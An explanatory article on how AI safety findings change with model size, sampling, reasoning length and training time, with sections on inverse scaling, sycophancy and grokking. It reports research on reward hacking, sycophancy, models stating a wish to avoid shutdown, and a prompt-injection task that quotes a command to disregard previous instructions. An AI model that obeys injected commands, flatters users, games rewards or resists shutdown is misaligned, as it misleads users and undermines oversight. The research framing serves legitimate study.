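# Safety results that hold only within certain ranges of compute, scale, search and context

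## What it means for a safety result to depend on resources

AI safety research tests whether AI systems behave as people want and whether particular methods make them behave better. In every test, the model has a certain size and training time, and the testers ask each question a certain number of times. Many findings hold only near those quantities. A model that refuses a dangerous request on the first try may comply on the thousandth, and a training method that removes a fault from a small model may worsen the same fault in a large one.

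### Models and what they consume

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which are programs that write text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about 3.5 English characters for Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, or weights, and an "8B model" has 8 billion of them.

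Training sets the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's mistakes. Each adjustment is a training step. Post-training then adapts the model to its intended use, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. People cannot grade millions of answers by hand, so developers commonly train a second network, a reward model, on human rankings of answers and use its scores instead. The score is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for is the true reward. The two can diverge even without further training, when a program samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one (best-of-N).

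Running a finished model takes resources too. Many current models write out their working before they answer. The tokens in this working are called reasoning tokens, and their number is the reasoning length. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account as it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that reasoning tokens count toward this limit, so a long chain of working leaves less room for everything else. Models also pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the degree of randomness, but Anthropic warns that answers can vary even at temperature 0.

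A resource axis is any quantity that people can raise or lower and that a safety result may depend on. Examples include model size, training steps, number of samples, reasoning length, context length, and the capability gap between an overseer and the model it judges. Another is the attack budget, meaning the attempts, computing power, data or skill that an attacker can use. Model size used to get most of the attention, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A safety test that varies only model size therefore now misses much of what changes from one system to the next.

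### The four parts of a claim

The sentence "this model refuses harmful requests" is too vague to test. A testable version has four parts: a safety property, meaning something measurable that people want to be true of the system; a threshold the measurement must reach; a range on each resource axis; and the conditions the testers hold fixed. For example, the claim could be that a model refuses (property) at least 99% of the time (threshold), for inputs of up to 8,000 tokens and up to ten attempts per request (ranges), on a named list of requests, at temperature 1, with a named judge scoring the answers (conditions).

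Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, uses a similar definition. Canale sets a safety target, which consists of an evaluation and a tolerated rate of violations, and asks how much of a resource a method needs to bring a model to that target. The resource, the method, the model's capability and its starting point must all be stated. The relation to capability may differ with another method or evaluation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. The harm rate they observe depends on the model, how they prompted it, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling procedure. A stricter judge raises the rate even though the model is unchanged, which is one reason Kaur wants laboratories to publish such details in a standard template.

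*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites two American safety limits from other industries: a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and a frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. Both limits include a unit of exposure, an hour or a year, and a failure rate for a language model needs one too. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a rate of one failure per million answers is a thousand times higher than a rate of one failure per day.

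Two more terms follow from the four parts. The tested range is the set of resource values at which someone measured the result. A regime is a range of resource values over which the result stays on the right side of its threshold or keeps the same direction. Testers choose the tested range but have to discover the regime, which may extend well beyond the values they tested.

### Shapes along an axis

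A safety property can vary with a resource in several ways. The simplest is a gradual decline as the resource increases. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions (you have an apple and an orange; how many fruits?) with irrelevant mathematics in the middle. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 85–90%. Researchers call this kind of decline "inverse scaling", most often when the resource is model size.

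A safety result can change from pass to fail without a sudden drop in accuracy. If accuracy declines gradually as reasoning gets longer, falling below 95% but staying above 80%, an evaluator who requires 95% will see the model start to fail at some reasoning length, while one who requires 80% will see it pass throughout. Both can correctly report different regimes from the same data.

A method's effect is the difference between a system with it and a system without it. The effect reverses when that difference changes sign, so that a method that helps at a low value of the resource does harm at a high one. Reversal is easy to confuse with a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose a method improves answers by 10 points at its best setting and by 6 points at twice that setting. Doubling the resource loses 4 points, but the method is still better than nothing, so its effect has not reversed.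 A curve that falls and then recovers is called U-shaped scaling.

Some curves are flat over long stretches. Engels and colleagues model skill at a task as a function of general ability in three pieces: flat below a minimum level, then rising steadily, then flat again. For example, the average toddler is in the lower flat range for chess and loses every game, while perfect tic-tac-toe players are in the upper one and always draw against each other. A test that covers only one flat range will find no dependence on ability, but that finding won't hold where skill rises. Performance can also stay flat for much of training and then improve, as in grokking, where a network fits its training data early and generalizes to new data only much later.

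### One failure in ten thousand

The number of attempts is the easiest axis on which to see a verdict change, because the arithmetic is short. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 1 in 10,000 attempts, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not alter the chances on the next. A single attempt goes well with probability 0.9999. For k attempts all to go well, that has to happen k times in a row, with probability 0.9999^k. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

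1 − (1 − p)^k, where p = 0.0001

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the same expression for repeated tries at a mathematics problem and for repeated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With p at 1 in 10,000 it gives these values:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
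| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The claim that the chance of at least one harmful answer is below 1% holds only up to 100 attempts, where the chance is 0.995%. The model's parameters and its failure rate per attempt don't change after that. The claim becomes false at 101 attempts because it covers all the attempts together, and each additional attempt raises the total chance of a harmful answer.

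At a failure rate of one in 10,000, 10,000 attempts produce exactly one failure on average, but a failure is not certain. Some runs of 10,000 contain two or three failures and more than a third contain none, so the probability of at least one is about 63%. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly gives the value of the probability formula as 1 for a million queries at a one-in-a-million failure rate. The average number of failures is 1, but the probability of at least one is again about 63%.

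Their experiment, though, shows the effect in real models. They gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and then 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Part of the increase could come from the change in temperature, but the share also rose steadily with more samples at temperature 1. The ranking of models also depended on the number of samples, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample counts and less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

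### When the attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failure and that attempts do not influence one another. If the chances differ but the attempts are still independent, the risk can still be calculated. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) multiply together each query's chance of not failing, so the risk over n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that query i fails. They found that this risk can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

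An average failure rate can mislead when applied to repeated attempts at one request, because those attempts share whatever is peculiar to that request. For example, two models could both have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The first has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt at any request. The second always fails on one request in 10,000 and never on the others. If each model receives 10,000 randomly drawn requests, once each, either has a 63% chance of failing at least once. If one randomly chosen request is repeated 10,000 times instead, the first model still has a 63% chance of failing at least once, but the second has a 0.01% chance.

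Real models fall between these extremes. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreaking prompts. On any single item, the chance that every attempt so far had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over items usually fell much more slowly, because a few items with tiny success rates came to dominate it. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, a 2026 paper on reasoning under token limits, accounts for this by replacing the single success rate with a distribution of rates across questions, and treats repeated samples as independent only once the question's own rate is given.

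Test sets have a similar weakness because their prompts often come from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a test of 10,000 prompts provides about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. Kaur counts all the probes by an expert who adapts each one to the last reply as a single trial.

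### Noise, and new kinds of input

A difference between two measurements may also be due to chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single response to a prompt matched the majority verdict from 20 responses 92.5% of the time, so a one-shot test would misclassify roughly one prompt in thirteen. With three responses per prompt, agreement rose to 95%.

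Extra samples therefore make the estimated failure rate per attempt more precise, and they also raise the chance of at least one failure. The estimate settles toward a fixed number, while the chance of at least one failure keeps rising toward certainty. Only the uncertainty in the estimate is noise, and it can remain large even in a test that looks thorough. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails on average once in 10,000 attempts will complete 10,000 independent trials without a failure 36.8% of the time. Testers would need about 30,000 trials to bring that below 5%.

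Gema and colleagues use a workable rule for deciding whether a curve shows a trend. They count a rise or fall in accuracy as a trend only if it exceeds 2% and the confidence intervals do not overlap. They call a change of that size noisy if the intervals overlap, and a smaller change flat. The rule matters most for curves that change direction. On one of their tasks, OpenAI's o3 seemed to improve and then decline with longer reasoning, and the paper calls this an inverted U in one place and a noisier trend in another.

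A safety result can fail because the kind of input changes, which is different from depending on a resource. Jones and colleagues point out that a model can pass its tests and fail in use because users send different queries from the testers', or because they send vastly more queries of the same sort. Only the second failure depends on a resource, the number of queries. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, with every resource unchanged. The two effects are hard to separate for some resources, such as context length. Lengthening an input means adding text, and the added text may matter more than the length, so a good experiment has to control what text is added.

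### Results that get worse and results that get better

Unfavorable safety results can hold only within certain ranges, just as favorable ones can. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models various faults and then trained them to produce similar outputs across related inputs or repeated samples. This training reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a scoring system, in 58% of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of ten runs at 70 billion. It reduced reliance on spurious correlations, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions ambiance, in 46% of runs on the smaller models and in nine of ten at 70 billion.

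Africa and Mani call the 70-billion-parameter results exploratory, since they ran each large configuration with a single random seed, and ten runs per fault is a small sample. If the pattern holds, a laboratory that tested only the smaller models would have kept the method for reward hacking and dropped it for spurious correlations, although at 70 billion parameters it did harm in the first case and worked in the second.

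## Model size: when larger models behave worse

Language models get worse at some tasks as they grow, even when the training method stays the same. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) defines inverse scaling as worsening performance at a task while the model improves at its training objective. For most language models that objective is predicting the next token, and prediction error falls steadily as developers add parameters, data and computing power. "Larger" is used loosely in this literature. *Inverse Scaling* orders models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which rises with both the parameter count and the amount of training text.

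Suppose four models, from smallest to largest, answer two-choice questions. Scores of 50%, 45%, 38% and 30% show inverse scaling. Scores of 50%, 38%, 30% and 45% are U-shaped, even though the largest model does worse than the smallest. Anyone who had tested only the first three of those models would have called the trend inverse. Scores that stay near 50% are flat, and the models may be guessing.

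### TruthfulQA

The term "inverse scaling" comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested four model families on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one open family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best model overall, a 175B version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a human participant. *TruthfulQA* proposes that the models imitate falsehoods people often write. Such a falsehood is a likely continuation of the question, so a model that predicts text better is more likely to produce it.

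The scoring rule favored small models because it counted an answer as truthful if it avoided saying anything false. For a question about what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but uninformative, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. But uninformative answers can't explain the whole drop in truthfulness with size. In a multiple-choice version, which ruled out such answers, a 6B GPT-Neo/J model was still 12% less truthful than a 125M one.

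The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the 175B GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. But GPT-Neo/J showed a similar trend, even though the questions were not filtered against those models. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so the wording of the questions was probably not the main problem.

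Scores have since risen. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports 70% truthful answers from an 8B version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a baseline of 61% for answers that are both true and informative; the best 2021 model scored 21%. Neither figure is strictly comparable with the old ones. In the 2026 experiments, rewording the instructions to the AI judge moved scores by 7 points on identical answers. Exposure to the questions also matters. One method gained 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with the benchmark and only 1 point when it did not. The old models' failure was clearly not permanent, but some of the improvement may come from familiarity with a public test.

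### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Each entrant submitted at least 300 examples and a plot of results on GPT-3 models. The organizers then ran the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of one model series. They also paid crowdworkers to check the answers to the winning tasks, since a test with a faulty answer key would show inverse scaling automatically. Training each model took between roughly 10^18 and 10^23 operations.

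The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000. The organizers awarded no second or grand prize, partly because many of the tasks did not convincingly show serious consequences in real use. They grouped the winners under four proposed causes.

One reason larger models can do worse is that they repeat memorized text instead of following the instruction. In the Memo Trap task, the model must write a quotation that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models more often ended it with the familiar "fonder". In a related task, Resisting Correction, the model must copy a sentence exactly, including its typo, and larger models more often corrected it. Extra training to follow instructions made this worse in two model series.

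A second cause is imitation of unwanted patterns in the training text, which TruthfulQA already illustrated. The prize task in this group, Modus Tollens, uses a form of argument that people often get wrong: if John has a pet, it is a dog; John has no dog; therefore John has no pet. In most series, small models accepted this valid conclusion almost every time and large ones almost never did. But the correct answer to every question in the set was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would score 100% without being able to reason logically. The decline is therefore weaker evidence of lost ability than it appears to be.

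NeQA consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as options. Small models guessed, while larger ones connected beagles with dogs, missed the negation and chose "dog", so their accuracy fell below chance. McKenzie and colleagues call the question without the negation a distractor task, meaning an easier task that resembles the real one. A model scores at chance if it can do neither task and below chance if it can do only the easier one. A still more capable model should manage the real task, so accuracy would rise again and the curve would be U-shaped.

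Correct examples can also mislead. Hindsight Neglect gives a model ten example bets, each labeled as a good or bad decision. Every good bet happened to win and every bad one to lose. The last question describes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The player wins, but the bet was still a bad decision. Small models scored near chance, while larger ones followed the pattern in the examples, treating the win as proof of a good decision, and consistently answered wrong.

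The Prompt Injection task is the most directly relevant to security. The model must repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any commands inside them, such as one to disregard its previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. Performance improved up to about 10^21 operations, as models learned to follow the format, and then worsened as they began to follow the planted commands. Tests on small models alone would have suggested that performance on the task improves with scale.

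### Larger models and the same tasks

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, which ranged from 1B to 540B parameters. Training the largest took 2,527 × 10^21 operations, about five times as many as for any model in the contest. Performance on six tasks became U-shaped, falling and then rising with model size. On four tasks it kept falling, and on one it improved steadily. McKenzie and colleagues later added results from OpenAI's GPT-4 where available.

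| Task | Proposed cause | PaLM, 1B to 540B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Memorized text | U-shaped, largest below smallest | No score |
| Memo Trap | Memorized text | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Below chance |
| Redefine | Memorized text | Inverse | No score |
| Prompt Injection | Memorized text | Inverse | No score |
| Modus Tollens | Imitation | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Near perfect |
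| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor | Inverse | Mixed |
| NeQA | Distractor | U-shaped, largest below smallest | No score |
| Sig Figs | Distractor | U-shaped | No score |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor | Inverse | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | U-shaped | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | Improves | Near perfect |

In four of the six U-shaped tasks, the 540B model still did worse than the 1B model. With only four sizes tested, the upturn can depend on a single result, from the largest model. The results are good evidence against assuming that a decline in performance will continue in larger models, but much weaker evidence that increasing size fixed the failures.

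The trends also depended on the prompt, so claims about model size on these tasks need to specify it. When Wei, Kim and colleagues put one solved example before each question, the trends on the four inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example included written reasoning, PaLM scored close to 100% on Modus Tollens at every size.

In 2025, Gema and colleagues ran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. All three models exceeded 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were near perfect on the two tasks with misleading examples. On Memo Trap, Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when it used extended reasoning. The experiment varied reasoning length instead of model size, so it provides recent scores but no new size trend. It also left out Prompt Injection, which McKenzie and colleagues had singled out as likely to keep getting worse.

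The contest rewarded people for finding inverse scaling, so its results are weak evidence of how common the problem is. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared pairs of smaller and larger models that handle both images and text, and found inverse scaling in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The share ranged from about 1% on MathVista, a mathematics test, to 14% on BLINK, a test of visual perception. Among text models, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which small models beat large ones, 66% to 42% on average. The researchers selected these problems because small models did better on them, so chance probably accounts for some of the gap. Inverse scaling seems uncommon on ordinary benchmarks, but it could still be common on tests built around a tempting error.

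### Agreeing with the user

The prize tasks mostly measure mistakes. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, tested behavior closer to the concerns of alignment research. The team had language models write large numbers of test questions and gave the questions to models of different sizes. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), one result was that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, which researchers call sycophancy.

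*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested whether the trend continued beyond Anthropic's largest model, at 52B. It used questions on politics, philosophy and language research that have no agreed answer, and had a fictional user state an opinion first. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from PaLM 8B to 62B, and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Wei, Huang and colleagues mention in a footnote that this may simply be because larger models are better at working out which option matches the user's view.

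The remedy that Wei, Huang and colleagues tested also depended on model size. They trained models on examples in which a claim's truth was unrelated to the user's opinion. After this training, the larger models rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 even when the user endorsed them, but the 8B model agreed with the false sums every time. They suspect that the smallest model could not tell true claims from false ones and so could not learn from the examples.

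Several later studies found the opposite trend. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models hold their position for more turns under pressure and change it less often. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that larger models give up correct answers less often when a user states an opinion, although a wrong opinion still lowered accuracy at every size. Larger models also tended to become more confident even when they abandoned a correct answer. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models with 0.6B to 20B parameters and found no clear link between size and how much being assigned an agreeable personality increased sycophancy.

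These results need not contradict the earlier ones. A larger model knows more, which helps it resist a false factual claim but not an opinion on a question with no right answer. The newer models were also trained differently. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that the term "sycophancy" covers two behaviors. Every model deferred to claims in the prompt straight after pre-training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every model after post-training. A size trend for one behavior may not hold for the other, so "larger models are more sycophantic" is too broad to be either true or false.

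### Stated self-preservation

Perez and colleagues also reported that larger models more often expressed a desire to preserve their goals and acquire resources, and that more training on human feedback increased the stated desire to avoid being shut down. These were answers to questionnaires, and a model that chooses "I am not okay with that" when asked about being unplugged may not be disposed to do anything about it.

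Later studies have mostly varied factors other than model size. Gema and colleagues reused the questions to study reasoning length and found a clear worsening in only one model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of how models act when they face shutdown or similar threats, one of which covered 16 models. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, partly because the scenarios often made a harmful act the only way to keep pursuing the assigned goal. Neither line of work compares model sizes within one family, so it is unclear whether the 2022 trend holds for current models.

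### What alignment training costs at each size

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the classic result on how model size changes the effects of a training method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model. Many researchers expected RLHF to make models less capable, a loss they call the alignment tax.

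Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to Anthropic models of up to 52B parameters, and its effect on ability tests reversed as the models grew. Small models lost accuracy across a wide range of standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. The 13B and 52B models improved when given no worked examples and stayed about level when given some. RLHF also lowered small models' scores on programming problems and raised those of large models, though giving the 52B model a good prompt without RLHF worked slightly better. On TruthfulQA, the benefit of RLHF grew with model size.

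Conflicting training aims also reduced accuracy less in larger reward models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13M-parameter model and by 1.5% in a 52B-parameter one.

Bai and colleagues warned in a footnote that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. In another footnote, they gave an alternative explanation for their result. They had collected the human feedback using 52B models, so the training data may have suited large models better for reasons unrelated to capacity. Nobody can separate the effect of capacity from that of the training data without repeating the experiment with feedback collected using models of each size.

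Anthropic's 2022 finding that safety training did not reduce large models' abilities has not held everywhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a large reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its abilities more. The experiment used a different method and model from Anthropic's, so it doesn't refute the 2022 finding, but it rules out the general claim that large models lose no ability from safety training. *aiXamine* (2026) compared sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and concluded that models need a minimum size to learn complex safety behavior. It also found that the choice of post-training method mattered more than size.

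### Whether scale removes failures or moves them

On Hindsight Neglect and Modus Tollens, models went from systematic error to nearly perfect scores. The distractor explanation predicts such recoveries, but it also predicts new failures, because a model that has mastered one task may now be able to do only the easy part of another.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) gives the best support for this second view. It grouped the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU into ten levels of difficulty and compared the results of 56 models. As training compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. Among smaller models the opposing trends roughly canceled out, so the overall score looked flat. Smaller models tended to overlook the negation in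 one hard question, about where heat "doesn't flow from", as in NeQA.

The sorting may have produced part of this pattern. Wu and Lo counted a question as hard if the smaller models did badly on it on average. If the smallest models guess and slightly larger ones commit to an answer, the questions that the slightly larger models get wrong will end up in the hard group, and performance on that group will decline. The later recovery is better evidence, because the models that recovered were not used to sort the questions.

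Many of the remaining failures also occur on tasks that require no advanced skill. GPT-4 failed to finish a quotation with the word "heavy", and Claude Opus 4 sometimes failed to count an apple and an orange when irrelevant mathematics surrounded the question. Like the older tasks, these contain a strong cue toward a wrong answer. More capable models ignore many cues that misled their predecessors, but they also recognize more patterns and so can respond to cues that a weaker model would miss.

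A failure can persist for some groups even when the average improves. *The Selective Safety Trap* tested models with 44,000 prompts across 16 demographic groups and found that differences in how well models protected the groups grew with parameter count. These differences can grow while the overall rate of harmful answers falls, even if every group is better protected than before.

On present evidence, scale removes particular failures but not the general kind of failure they belong to. This conclusion rests on a limited range of models. According to Canale, most of the closest studies of how safety varies with size, effort or capability use two to five model sizes or mix unrelated families, and many stop at 70B parameters. Detecting a U-shaped trend takes at least three sizes, which must fall on both sides of the turning point.

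## Training length: grokking and other late changes

Even when a network's size is fixed, the same test can give opposite results at two points in one training run. The clearest case is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking*, a study of small networks that learned arithmetic tables.

In grokking, a model's accuracy on unseen test examples gets close to 100% only long after its accuracy on the training examples does. In ordinary training, the two reach that level at steps that are close together. The threshold for "close to 100%" is a matter of choice. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses 90%, while *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires test accuracy to average above 98% over 40 consecutive measurements.

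During the delay, the network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones, just as it would in ordinary overfitting. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from these accuracy figures. They have to keep training to find out, but the usual response to overfitting is to stop.

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again, whereas grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and performing well on unseen examples. Researchers usually describe double descent as a function of parameter count, but it can also appear over the course of training, and it can accompany grokking. In one of Power and colleagues' runs, the loss on unseen examples, which measures how much probability the network gives to wrong answers, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again.

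### Learning to add on a clock

Most grokking experiments use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 from any sum above 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs to add. Researchers train the network on a random share of them and test it on the rest. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, with no hint that 5 comes after 4, so it has to work out the missing sums from the ones in its training data.

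In Power and colleagues' best-known example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible equations. It got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 steps but took almost a million to do as well on the equations it hadn't seen. A test at step 50,000 would have shown hardly any generalization.

Less training data lengthened the delay before generalization without lowering the final accuracy, at least within a certain range. On a task that combined permutations of five objects, with roughly 25–30% of the data used for training, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. Most of the experiments stopped at 100,000 steps, and a few operations had not generalized by then even with 95% of the data. Those runs were too short to show whether they would have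 generalized later.

The other main influence is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so that only weights that keep helping on the training examples stay large. Power and colleagues ran their million-step example without it to show how late generalization can start. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) compared training with and without weight decay on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the sums for training. Every run with weight decay generalized within 6,000 steps, while some runs without it took more than 500,000.

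### The circuit that forms before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113, with weight decay. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here was also one training step.

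The trained network adds by rotating around a circle. It first turns each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine. It then adds the angles for a and b with standard identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Finally, for every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1, the highest possible value, when c is correct. One frequency would leave little margin, because there is always a wrong answer that scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the results for five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them. Removing these five frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

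Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for the circuit in earlier saved copies of the network. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behavior. One is the loss when the output keeps only the five frequencies, which falls as the circuit forms. The other is the training loss when those frequencies are removed from the output, which rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

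| Phase | Epochs | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit formed over thousands of epochs while test performance barely changed. Test performance jumped only when weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers, which had been interfering with the output on unseen sums. The change inside the network was gradual, but scoring each answer as right or wrong makes it look more abrupt.

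Progress measures could in principle warn testers that a network is about to change, but the ones Nanda and colleagues used couldn't have, because the researchers identified the five frequencies in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures by analyzing the end of training, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say that they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

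### Why the general solution replaces the memorized one

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network that already answers every training example correctly would still change. Suppose the network contains two circuits that both fit the training data, one that has memorized the answers and one that follows a general rule. Training rewards confidence in correct answers, which makes the weights larger, while weight decay shrinks them. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights.

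If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, grokking follows. The network memorizes first, and further training then strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorizing one, because this keeps the answers confident with smaller weights overall. Test accuracy rises once the general circuit dominates the output. Varma and colleagues checked this explanation in a simple simulation. Test performance never improved when they made the general circuit less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they made both circuits equally quick to learn.

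The amount of training data determines whether the memorizing or the generalizing circuit is more efficient. The memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, so its efficiency falls as the dataset grows. The generalizing circuit's efficiency stays the same because its rule already covers the new examples. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. The network should eventually generalize if its dataset is larger than that, and otherwise should keep the memorized solution.

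This led to the untested prediction that a network that has already generalized should lose the ability if it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they answered every example correctly, then continued training them on a small part of it. Test accuracy fell, in many cases almost to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this ungrokking. It requires no new or misleading examples. As the theory had predicted, the dataset size at which it began did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

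Near the critical size, networks can also stop improving partway. Out of 200 runs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, such as 83%. Others paused at a middling level and then improved. One run, which used 12% of the possible sums, stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. The researchers picked that run as an illustration, so it is not typical, but it shows that even a long plateau can end.

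The critical size also depends on what the network learned earlier. Networks that had already generalized kept a test accuracy of around 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples, while one trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. A tester who knows only the final dataset and the number of steps may therefore be unable to predict a network's behavior.

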